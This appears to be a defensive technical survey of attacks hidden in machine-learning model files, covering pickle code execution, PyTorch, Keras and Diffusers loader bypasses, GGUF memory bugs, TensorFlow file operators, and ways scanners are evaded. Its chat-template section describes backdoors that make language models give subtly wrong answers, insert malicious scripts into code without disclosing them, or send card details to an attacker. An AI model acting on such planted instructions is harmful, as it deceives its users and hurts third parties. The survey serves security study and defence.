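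A load-time attack is neither weight-level nor graph-level, because the user may still receive the unmodified model, G(x; θ). The three tests for locating a backdoor therefore don't help. The hashes of the tensors and the graph can both match a trusted copy, retraining happens only after the code has run, and the swap test can set off the attack because it involves loading the suspect file.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` by default writes a zip archive that stores the pickled objects in a file called `data.pkl` and the raw numbers in a separate folder called `data`. An attacker can make code run at load time by changing only `data.pkl`. A hash of the whole archive would reveal this change, but a hash of the numbers would not.

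### How pickle runs a program

The virtual machine that runs a pickle file's instructions keeps its working data on a stack, a pile of items that it adds to and removes from at the top. Most instructions put simple values on the stack or combine them into lists and other structures. A few import a Python function or class by name, or call one that is already on the stack. When the machine stops, the item on top becomes the loaded object.

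The program below is harmless. The table leaves out the version marker that would come first in a real file.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins pow` | Imports Python's function for raising a number to a power | pow |
| `BININT1 2` | Adds the number 2 | pow, 2 |
| `BININT1 3` | Adds the number 3 | pow, 2, 3 |
| `TUPLE2` | Packs the top two items into a pair | pow, (2, 3) |
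| `REDUCE` | Removes the pair and the function, calls the function on the pair, and adds the result | 8 |
| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top item | (empty) |

The user receives the number 8, which does not appear in the file. The loader got it by calling a function that the file's writer chose, and the call finished before the user could look at the result.

Pickle works this way because some Python objects are hard to store as plain values. A programmer can write a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Pickle records both when it saves the object and calls the function when it loads the file. In an ordinary PyTorch model, these calls rebuild tensors. But standard pickle does not check that a function is meant for rebuilding objects, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The file can still load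 a working model afterwards, so the user may notice nothing. Kellas and colleagues note that people have publicised this danger since 2011.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

Abandoning pickle would have made many existing models unusable. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle model. PyTorch's developers instead kept the format and wrote a more restricted interpreter to read it, which programmers select with the setting `weights_only=True`.

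The restricted machine looks up each name in a list of allowed names instead of importing whatever the file specifies. It stops with an error if the name is missing, so the example above would fail at its first instruction. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the list contains tensors and their storage, number types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and two standard Python containers. Users can add classes and functions they trust. Some instructions are also restricted. For example, a file can append items only to a Python list.

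PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13, but for years programmers had to turn it on themselves. It became the default in test builds in November 2024 and for ordinary users in version 2.6, in January 2025. The developer mikaylagawarecki, who announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, wrote that PyTorch had warned users about it since version 2.4. The announcement's example of the danger is an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training runs, partly by putting malicious code into saved models.

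Any program can still turn the restriction off, and some have to. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model the restricted loader would reject. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The loading function in flair, an affected text-processing library, turns the restriction off for every model, so its users may not know that the protection is gone. PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for older files that contain a whole Python model object and not just a table of weights. An administrator can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to impose the restriction on every call to `torch.load`, even in code that turns it off.

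A single list of permitted classes and functions can't suit every library. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's source code to work out which ones its models need, then permits only those. In tests it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. Users would still need another way to load the fifth of harmless models that it rejected. An attacker might also find a way to misuse the permitted functions, as Kellas and colleagues acknowledge.

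### The 2025 flaw in weights-only loading

CVE-2025-32434 allowed a malicious file to run code even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. PyTorch's documentation had described `weights_only=True` as safe, according to the advisory in OSV's *PyTorch*, part of a public database of flaws in open-source software. Users who had followed the official advice were therefore also at risk.

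The flaw let some files bypass the restricted machine. `torch.load` also accepted files in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format that contains a program as well as weights, and passed them to a separate loader without those restrictions. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of a conference talk by researchers from Alibaba Cloud, describes this route. The researchers found two built-in TorchScript operators that could write and read files, and used them to run code through vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The summary doesn't give a CVE number, but its description fits this flaw. PyTorch's developers fixed it by preventing `torch.load` from using the TorchScript loader when the restriction is on.

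PyTorch 2.6 brought both the fix and the new default. However, many projects specify an exact version of PyTorch so that an update can't break them, and Conference Intel reports that this left users exposed long after the fix was available.

### Lambda layers in Keras

Most layers in a Keras model are standard, so the model file needs to store only their names, settings and weights. A Lambda layer is an exception because it turns any Python function into a layer, which is convenient for a small calculation that Keras doesn't provide. To save the layer, Keras can store the function's compiled code in the model file. Keras may call that function while it reconnects the layers during loading, so the code can run before the user supplies any input.

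The same feature can therefore be used for two kinds of attack. If the function changes the model's answers when the input contains a trigger, it is a graph-level backdoor, because it runs as part of the model's calculation. If it steals a password while Keras is rebuilding the model, it is a load-time attack.

Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode, on by default, which refuses to rebuild such functions from a file. Several flaws that came to light in 2025 defeated it:

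- **CVE-2025-1550:** A Keras file's configuration gives the Python module and name of each component to rebuild. Keras would import and call functions from outside its own library, so an attacker had no need for a Lambda layer. Keras 3.9 fixed this.
- **CVE-2025-9906:** The configuration could make the loader call Keras's own function for turning safe mode off. Keras then loaded the rest of the file without protection.
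- **CVE-2025-9905:** Safe mode had no effect on models in the older HDF5 format, although the user could still request it and received no error.

Keras fixed the last two in its 3.11 releases. In the first flaw, as in pickle's original problem, a file could specify which function to import. Keras stores its configuration as readable text, not as instructions for a virtual machine, but that gave no protection once the loader called the functions named in the text.

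### Code that comes with the repository

Loading a model in safetensors format can also require running a stranger's code. If the user's library doesn't yet include the model's architecture, the publisher can add Python files to the repository that implement it. Loading the model then means downloading and running those files.

Hugging Face's libraries have a setting for this called `trust_remote_code`. Zaban and Shani describe how it should work in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. If the repository's configuration refers to custom code, loading stops with an error that links to the code. The user is supposed to read that code and then reload the model with `trust_remote_code=True`.

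The setting only records the user's consent. Once the user has agreed, the publisher's code runs with all of the user's permissions. The protection therefore depends on the user reading the code properly and on the library detecting every case where it is about to run such code.

The second condition failed in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. Transformers has several implementations of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, and an internal setting determines which one it uses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) explains that an attacker could set this value through `config.json`, the plain text settings file that accompanies a model. If the value was the name of a Hugging Face repository, loading the model with the standard command was enough to make Transformers download code from that repository and run it.

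OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* attributes the flaw to three combined weaknesses. Transformers copied settings from the file without filtering them, did not properly check the ones meant for internal use, and ran the downloaded code without isolating it from the rest of the computer. It did not check `trust_remote_code` at any point in this sequence, so it did not ask the user for permission. A reviewer who looked only for Python files in the model's repository could also have missed the attack, because the malicious code was in a different repository.

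Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw, and the record lists every earlier version as affected. That record comes from huntr, a company that pays researchers to report vulnerabilities, not from Hugging Face.

### When the check and the load are separate

Diffusers, by contrast, did check for custom code, but not at the point where it loaded the code. Its download function fetched the repository, read the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not permitted. Another part of the program later read the configuration again, checked separately for custom code, and ran any it found without checking for permission again. An attacker therefore had to find a case in which the download function missed custom code that the later part detected.

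Researchers reported three such flaws in 2026:

| Flaw | What went wrong | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | The check looked at the wrong repository, or didn't run because the model was already on the user's disk | The user took custom code from a second repository, or loaded a local folder that contained some |
| CVE-2026-44827 | With no custom code specified, the loader turned Python's empty value, `None`, into text and looked for a file of that name | The user loaded the attacker's model in the normal way |
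| CVE-2026-45804 | The check and the load used different versions of the repository | The attacker changed the repository between two downloads |

A careful user might download a model to inspect it, then load the copy from a local folder. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains that Diffusers never called its download function in this case, and the permission check was inside that function. Even explicitly setting `trust_remote_code=False` would have had no effect.

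Exploiting CVE-2026-44827 required the least from the victim. According to GCVE's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the configuration could look entirely normal and the model could work as expected. The only visible clue was an oddly named Python file in the repository.

The third flaw depended on timing. Unless the user specifies a version, Diffusers takes the latest version of a Hugging Face repository. It made two requests, one for the configuration and one for everything else. If the publisher uploaded a new version between the requests, Diffusers checked the old configuration but used the new one. According to OSV's *Diffusers* (2026), the gap lasted about half a second in local tests, while Zaban and Shani give about 0.3 seconds.

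An attacker could not expect to catch a particular person in so short a time, but repeated changes to a popular model would catch somebody. If a change fell between the two requests in one download out of a thousand, a model with 50,000 new downloads a day would have about 50 victims a day. The attack did not work on users who already had all the files. It also failed when users specified a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository, because both requests then returned the same content.

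Zaban and Shani trace all of these flaws to a single cause, a time-of-check to time-of-use error. That term fits CVE-2026-45804 exactly but the others only loosely, because they could be exploited even if nobody changed the repository. The advisory for CVE-2026-44827 treats it as a separate defect in how the program built a filename. In all three cases the check was in the wrong place, so one change could fix them all. Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers moved the check into the function that loads all custom code, whether from Hugging Face or the user's disk. Earlier versions have all three flaws, and the maintainers describe upgrading as the only complete remedy.

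Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in Transformers. In this case the user does give permission, but for some kinds of model the library then fetches the code separately and may receive a newer version than the one the user read. Transformers prints a warning that the file has changed and runs it anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the report, though Zaban and Shani name no version that fixes the problem. A trusted publisher, or someone who has taken over a trusted publisher's account, could exploit this most easily, because users are less likely to read the code again. Pinning both the code and the model to specific versions would prevent the substitution.

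### Memory errors in file readers

All the attacks so far use a feature designed to run code. A format with no such feature can still be dangerous if the program that reads it has a bug.

The main program for running GGUF models, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++. In these languages, a program reserves a block of memory before copying data into it, and nothing automatically stops it from writing past the end. Data written past the end may overwrite something else the program needs. This usually causes a crash, but an attacker who controls what the program writes may be able to make it run code of their choice.

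A GGUF file contains numbers that describe its contents, such as the number of tensors and the length of each string. The program that loads the file uses these numbers to decide how much memory to reserve, and an attacker can set them to any value. In CVE-2024-23496, the problem was the length of a string. The program reserved one byte more than the stated length, to leave room for a zero that marks the end.

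A one-byte counter, for example, can hold values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0. If a file gave a length of 255, a program using such a counter would add 1 and calculate that it needed 0 bytes. It would reserve no usable space but still try to copy in 255 bytes. GGUF uses much larger counters, but they also return to 0 when they exceed their maximum. A program can prevent this error by rejecting impossible lengths before it reserves any memory. The developers of llama.cpp fixed this flaw in early 2024, along with similar ones involving the numbers of tensors and settings.

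GGUF is considerably safer than pickle, which runs code by design. A GGUF file might still run code through a programming error in the software that loads it, but the attacker needs a suitable bug in the version that the victim uses, and developers can fix the bug without changing the format. The safetensors loader is less exposed to this type of error because it is written mainly in Rust, which checks array bounds.

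PyTorch's restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) has had memory errors too. The documentation warns that this setting doesn't prevent a file from crashing or overloading the program, and that memory corruption might still be possible. It also warns that a file can load normally but produce a malformed object that corrupts memory when other code later uses it.

This warning proved justified in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24747, which consisted of two missing checks. First, the restricted machine let a file apply the instruction that adds an entry to a dictionary (a Python structure that stores values under names) to other kinds of object, which could corrupt memory. Second, PyTorch did not check whether the archive contained as many numbers as the file declared. Neither error involved a forbidden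 function, so the list of permitted names could not have stopped an attack that used them.

PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected, including 2.6.0, which had fixed the TorchScript problem and made restricted loading the default. The Linux distribution Debian supplies 2.6.0 with its trixie release, and its security tracker page *CVE-2026-24747* lists that package as vulnerable.

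## File access by graph operators, and instructions hidden in chat templates

A model that loads without executing hidden code can still harm the user's computer when it runs, because some graph formats include operators that read files or contact other machines. A model file can also hold instructions that a language model reads without the user's knowledge, or bytes that the runtime never reads.

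### TensorFlow operators that reach outside the model

Most operators take in numbers and return numbers. TensorFlow also provides operators for supporting tasks, such as reading training data, loading a vocabulary or printing values for debugging. Two of them, `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, read and write files. A SavedModel can include such operators in its graph, where they run on the computer of anyone who uses the model.

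Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, looked for TensorFlow functions that an attacker could misuse in this way. They identified the persistent functions, which TensorFlow writes into the saved model, and then used language models to classify what each one can do. TensorFlow 2.15.0 had 1,083 persistent functions, dangerous or not, and they used 20 of them to build four complete attacks. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the four.

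*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which monitors models while they run, describes what each attack does:

- **Leaking a file:** the model reads a private file, such as a key for logging in to other machines, and sends it to the attacker's server.
- **Exposing an address:** the model contacts the attacker's server, which reveals the victim's IP address.
- **Running code:** the model writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so other programs load the attacker's version.
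- **Opening remote access:** the model adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the victim's computer.

All four attacks act during inference, when the monitoring tool detected all of them. Unlike Keras Lambda layers, they don't depend on Python code stored in the model. The attacker can use only operators that TensorFlow already has, so the third attack writes a file and relies on another program to run it.

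In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) describe a similar search of TensorFlow 2.18.0. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells a model scanner. Their AI agent read TensorFlow's source code and documentation and searched the web for unofficial descriptions of each function. They checked the results by hand, partly because the agent's example code did not always work. The table shows some of the operators they found.

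| Operator | Ordinary purpose | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | Loads a table, such as a vocabulary | Can read a file |
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Reads records to make a dataset | Can read a file |
| `PrintV2` | Prints values for debugging | Can add text to a file |
| `DebugIdentity` | Passes a tensor on unchanged and reports it to a debugger | Can send data to another machine |

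A scanner that looks only for obvious names such as `WriteFile` would miss these. Rejecting every operator that can access a file isn't practical, because a harmless language model may need one to load its vocabulary.

TensorFlow's maintainers regard this power as part of the design. In their security policy, they equate using an untrusted model or graph with running untrusted code, and they tell users to run such models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. According to an older version of the policy, a graph may read and write files, use the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the program that runs it.

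These are graph-level attacks because the harm comes from added operators, and the weights can stay unchanged. Loading the weights into a trusted graph removes the attack, but retraining does not. Unlike a graph-level backdoor, these operators don't have to change the model's output. `DebugIdentity`, for example, returns the tensor it receives. In the earlier notation, G′(x; θ) can equal G(x; θ) for every input x. Testing the model's answers would then not reveal the attack, which needs no trigger.

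Security companies differ on when file operators run. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301*, a guide to one of the company's warnings, says that a SavedModel contains code that runs when the model is loaded. Protect AI's *PAIT LITERT 301* covers the same operators in LiteRT, Google's format for phones and other small devices, and says that they run at inference. Both are possible, because TensorFlow executes most of a graph only when it receives an input but carries out some initialisation steps, such as filling a vocabulary table, while loading the model.

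### File paths and custom operators in ONNX

An ONNX file can make the loader open other files, even though the standard ONNX operators include nothing like `ReadFile`. The file can list paths to separately stored tensors, and the loader copies the bytes at those paths into memory as weights.

The path should lead to a file in the model's own folder. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker can write a path that leads out of the model's folder to a private file elsewhere on the disk. This is called path traversal, and a loader has to check for it. The ONNX project's Python package did not do so in versions before 1.13.0 (CVE-2022-25882). The fix was incomplete, and attackers could still bypass it in versions through 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318).

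After a private file is copied into a tensor, its bytes are still on the victim's machine, so the attacker also needs to see the model's output. An online service that runs models uploaded by strangers would be an obvious target, since an attacker could upload a model that outputs the tensor. The flaw is less serious for someone who runs a downloaded model privately. This is closer to a load-time attack than a graph-level one, because the file path belongs to a tensor rather than an operator, and the loader reads the file before the model computes anything.

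Custom operators are a more direct route to the host computer. A graph can call an operator that the runtime doesn't have if the user's program first loads a native library (a file of compiled machine code) that implements it. In ONNX, the model file holds only the operator's name, connections and settings, so an attacker also has to get the library onto the user's machine, for example by publishing it beside the model with instructions to install it. As with custom Python files in a repository, the user has to decide whether to trust the code, but compiled code is much harder to read.

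Once the program loads the library, the attacker's code has all the program's permissions. A reviewer examining the graph sees an unfamiliar operator name but not what the operator does. TensorFlow also supports custom operators, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* warns that malicious ones can run code without affecting the model's performance, so the user may never notice.

### How a chat template changes what the model reads

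A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its author. The chat template converts this list into the single piece of text that the language model takes as input, with markers that show where each message begins and ends. Most templates are small programs in Jinja, a templating language that supports conditions and loops. The runtime executes the template before each reply.

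The harmless template below is in plain words instead of Jinja. It formats the conversation, but it also adds two instructions of its own.

```
write "Answer in one paragraph."
if the latest user message contains "recipe":
    write "Give all quantities in grams."
for each message in the conversation:
    write a marker for its author, then the message
write a marker that tells the model to reply
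```

| What the user types | What the template puts before it |
|---|---|
| Suggest a film for tonight | Answer in one paragraph. |
| Suggest a pancake recipe | Answer in one paragraph. Give all quantities in grams. |

The chat window shows neither instruction. A user who asked for a pancake recipe would get quantities in grams and would probably assume the model tends to use grams. An attacker can use the same kind of condition to add a harmful instruction.

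Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack in this way. Let m be the conversation and T the original template, so that the model receives the text T(m). The attacker replaces T with T′, where

T′(m) = p + T(m) if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here p is the attacker's instruction, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The instruction comes before everything else, including any system prompt from the company that runs the model. Models learn in training to give high priority to instructions in this position.

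The model's answer is G(T′(m); θ), where only the template T′ differs from the honest version. The hashes of the graph G and the weights θ therefore match those of a trusted copy, and retraining doesn't affect the template. The swap test works only if the tester also replaces the template. When the trigger is absent, both templates produce exactly the same text for the model, so no test without the trigger can distinguish them.

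A malicious template could also run code on the host computer through CVE-2024-34359, a vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models. The developers fixed it by restricting what a template can do. That restriction doesn't stop hidden instructions, which need only the conditional statements and text that legitimate templates use.

### Pillar Security's demonstration

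Pillar Security published the attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a GGUF version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with an altered chat template. The model answered general questions and told jokes normally, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction to include a malicious script. Fogel gives no success rate, and Pillar sells a product that scans for such templates.

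Phi-4-mini was a good choice for an attacker because it needs a special template to use tools, so users expect its template to be unusual. Fogel considers simpler models a lower risk, since runtimes often use their own templates for them instead of the one in the file.

Someone who checked the template on Hugging Face could still have missed the attack. A repository often holds several GGUF files with different levels of quantisation, but the website displayed the template from only the first. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a malicious one in the file that most people download. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, didn't show templates in its model search.

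Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the issue was how the website displayed templates, not a vulnerability, but that it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio said that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

### Tests on 18 models

Fogel and Cohen's group then measured how well such templates work on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights each. They ran each model in all four combinations of clean or altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. This shows whether the phrase or the altered template has any effect alone.

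In the first experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a user might easily type on their own. When the phrase appeared, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

| Model | Correct with clean template, no trigger | Correct with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
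| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. Accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on average unless both the trigger and the altered template were present.

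Larger models were generally easier to subvert. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, accuracy under attack fell as model size increased. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to more capable models following an attacker's instructions as reliably as anyone else's, but they note that their study shows only a correlation. Qwen 3 4B did much better than average, still answering about two thirds of the questions correctly under attack.

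In the second experiment, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the template told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90% of cases when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to hide it in an HTML comment, and 67% when told to encode it. The abstract's claim of success rates above 80% holds for only two of these three versions. No model produced the address under the other conditions.

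The paper also reports tests on four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the other three differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. These tests covered only three of the 18 models, but the result is unsurprising because each runtime executes the same template and passes the same text to the model.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes another attack of this type, in which the template inserts a backdoor instruction into the system prompt. It applies the method to classification tasks, where the model chooses its answer from a fixed set of labels.

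### Models that use tools

A model that controls other software can act on a hidden instruction without anyone reading its output. Fogel and colleagues tested this with browser-use, a program that lets a language model operate a web browser. The words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on ordinary payment pages, triggered the instruction. In all four triggered trials, the model sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase. In three trials that never reached the payment page, it sent nothing.

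According to the notes on reproducing this test, the researchers gave the server the malicious template as a separate file at startup. The trials therefore show what such a template can make a model do, but not that this setup would have loaded the template from a downloaded GGUF file.

A second demonstration used OpenHands, which lets a model write and edit software. When the developer asked the model to make an application "production ready", it did the legitimate work but also added the attacker's script to the web page, without mentioning the script in its explanation. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the page, so the harm would reach people who had never used the model.

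The group also tested three models on two standard benchmarks for AI agents, in 3,868 runs. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 60.9% for Mistral 8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% for Qwen 3 8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower rate mostly to the model running out of space while reasoning or concentrating on the user's task, and don't consider it a sign of better safety. But concentrating on the user's task does suggest some resistance to the attack, even if nobody designed it.

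On the other collection, Agent Security Bench, the rate for Mistral was 83.0%. GPT-OSS already chose the attacker's tool in 17.2% of runs without an attack, and the altered template raised this to 33.5%. Two defences that mark or surround untrusted text lowered Mistral's rate only to 78.7% and 82.0%. A third, which warns the model to ignore suspicious instructions, cut the rate to 36.2% but stopped the model from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

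These defences look for hostile instructions in what users, websites and tools send to the model. A template adds its instruction after those checks, in a trusted part of the model's input. A later check on the model's actions could still stop the attack. For example, it could block an attempt to send card details to an unfamiliar server, or flag an unexpected script in generated code. Fogel and colleagues did not test defences of this kind.

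### What a reader of the template could find

Unlike a backdoor in the weights, a malicious template is readable text. The additions in this study took fewer than ten lines, while a legitimate template can run to hundreds. Comparing the template with the original publisher's version would reveal them, but companies often edit templates for good reasons, so a difference alone is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker can also split up or encode the trigger phrase to make the condition harder to recognise.

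In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey looking for templates with unusual instructions, counted about 219,000 files in January 2026, so the two projects probably counted differently. If the figure of 3,130 is right, people could realistically review every template and then concentrate on new ones.

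Removing conditions from the template language would break tool use and other legitimate features, and would also remove a possible defence. When Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-oriented template with a similar system prompt, models refused malicious requests 12.5% more often on average and still answered all the harmless ones. Such a template protects against hostile users, but not against an attacker who controls the template.

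### Bytes that the runtime never reads

A GGUF file can carry malware without giving the model any instructions, because the space after the last tensor goes unread. Suppose the tensor data starts at byte 10,000 and the last tensor ends 50,000 bytes later. The file should then be 60,000 bytes long, apart from any padding. If it is 75,000 bytes long, the extra 15,000 bytes have no role in the model. They could contain an entire program, and the model would still load and answer normally.

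Hashing only the tensors and the graph would miss the extra bytes, but hashing the whole file would reveal them if the user had a trusted copy to compare. Even without a trusted copy, the header and the file's length are enough to show that the extra bytes are there. Saving the tensors and settings to a new file would leave them out.

An attacker can't append a program to a safetensors file in this way, because the loader rejects bytes that belong to no tensor. But the loader doesn't check that the model uses every tensor, so an attacker could declare an unused tensor and store a program in it. An attacker could also hide data in the real weights.

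Data can be hidden in a model's weights because the model doesn't need the weights' full precision. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 23 fraction bits. Changing the last eight alters the number by at most about 0.003%, which rarely affects a neural network's performance. In a model with 100 million weights, those bits could hold 100 megabytes of hidden data.

*EvilModel* (2021) replaced neurons' weights with pieces of malware, fitting 36.9 megabytes into a 178-megabyte AlexNet with no more than a 1% loss in accuracy. To achieve this, it added batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through a layer, to the network's fully connected layers. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, did not flag the result because the malware was spread across the weights in pieces, leaving no recognisable file to detect.

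EvilModel is a weight-level attack by the definition used here, since it changes θ. But it changes the weights to store data, not to alter the model's answers, so a search for triggers would find nothing. The hidden data are also fragile, because quantisation discards data stored in the low-order bits and fine-tuning can overwrite them.

Neither appended bytes nor malware in the weights can run by itself. Something else has to extract the program and start it, such as separate malware already on the computer or a user who runs a command the model printed, as in the November 2026 campaign that Düzgün found.

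## What model scanners check and what they miss

Few users can read every instruction, operator and number in a model they download, so many rely on a scanner, a tool that inspects the file for signs of tampering. Each scanner examines only some parts of a file, so a clean result means only that it found nothing in those parts. Most scanners look for code that would run during loading, while others examine the graph or the chat template. Finding a backdoor in the weights requires a different kind of test.

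### Comparing imports with a list

The simplest scanners for pickle files collect the names of the Python functions and classes that a file would import and compare them with a list. This is quick, and it is safe because the scanner reads the file's instructions without executing them.

PickleScan and Protect AI's ModelScan use lists of forbidden functions, such as those that run operating-system commands. Hugging Face built PickleScan with Microsoft, according to JFrog. Trail of Bits' Fickling uses a list of permitted imports and warns about any others. It also traces how data moves through the file's program. Hugging Face's website runs a version of PickleScan that uses both kinds of list. If an import is on neither list, the site shows it to users and leaves them to judge it.

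A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that its maintainers haven't thought of. The pickle program in the earlier example imported Python's `pow` function to calculate 2³. Suppose a scanner forbids `pow`, but some library contains a function named `cube` that calls `pow` internally. A file that imports `cube` still produces 8, and the scanner doesn't flag it because `cube` isn't on its list. Many functions in Python's libraries wrap other functions this way.

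A permitted list avoids this problem but, like the one in PyTorch's restricted loader, it can't cover everything that legitimate models need, so it causes false alarms. Kellas and colleagues describe one for `ner-english-fast`, a popular model from the flair library that finds names in text. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. The researchers had to review the model's operations by hand and then read flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

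### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that the site scans every file in a repository each time somebody commits a change. A file without a badge hasn't necessarily passed, because it may be waiting for a scan or the scan may have failed. By 2026 the site showed results from five scanners:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any file, and dangerous loading instructions in PyTorch and pickle files |
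| Hugging Face's PickleScan | Suspicious imports in pickle files |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Attacks that use pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog | Harmful code inside model files |
| VirusTotal | Anything that one of its many antivirus engines recognises |

Antivirus engines such as ClamAV mainly compare files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, says the engine checks a model file for loading risks in milliseconds. But a new attack has no signature yet, and an engine that can't parse model formats may miss code inside model files. When somebody uploaded a test file to VirusTotal with one pickle program hidden behind another, only one of 77 engines flagged it.

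Vendors claim that commercial scanners look more deeply. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, JFrog's tool analyses the code inside a model file before raising an alarm, because such code is not always malicious. Protect AI says that Guardian examines the possible execution paths in PyTorch and pickle files, including those that depend on other libraries. Both descriptions come from the companies or their partner, and neither includes an error rate.

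The five results are also less independent than they look. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its service, so two clean results on the same page could come from checking the file against much the same list.

Harmful code can also be in an ordinary Python file beside the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found an account publishing fake models that stole credentials. The account's second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

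### Gaps in the lists

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for attacks that scanners would miss. Their tool, PickleCloak, analyses the source code of Python libraries to find functions an attacker could misuse, then uses a language model to write a test file for each one. They tested these files on four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online service.

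| Blind spot | Why scanners miss the code | Cases found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened containers | The library unpacks an archive or compressed file that the scanner can't open | 22 | All four scanners missed 19 |
| Scanner errors | An unusual file makes the scanner stop, but the victim's library still loads it | 9 | All four missed 7 |
| Unlisted functions | The file calls a function that isn't on the forbidden list | 133 | The best scanner missed 89%, and the others nearly all |

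For the container tests, Liu and colleagues used a function that every scanner forbids, so any scanner that opened the container should have raised an alarm. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three of the 22 cases, at least one of them incompletely.

The unlisted functions came from Python itself and from NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, common libraries for mathematics and data. PickleCloak found 104 of them automatically, and the researchers added 29 by hand. Four of the 133 are harmless alone but help disguise other calls.

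These attacks need only two things on the victim's computer: a loader that doesn't restrict imports and the library that the file uses, which a machine-learning user may well have already. PyTorch's weights-only setting stops the attacks that call unlisted functions. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested the setting on 57 of Liu's files, and it rejected them all. A newer version of PickleScan flagged only seven of them, and ModelScan flagged none, even though the attacks were public by then.

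Some software developers fixed the problems that Liu and colleagues reported, and others declined. Protect AI improved its online scanner, and the Keras developers closed one route in version 3.9.0. Nvidia closed one of two routes in NeMo, its toolkit for building models, but postponed closing the other for a year because any fix would have made the program unusable. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, said the route in their program was an intended feature. Scanners will therefore have to handle some of these containers for as long as people use them.

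### Watching a model load

ModelTracer instead loads the model in a sandbox and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if loading the file starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It doesn't rely on the names of Python functions, so an attacker can't evade it by calling `cube` instead of `pow`.

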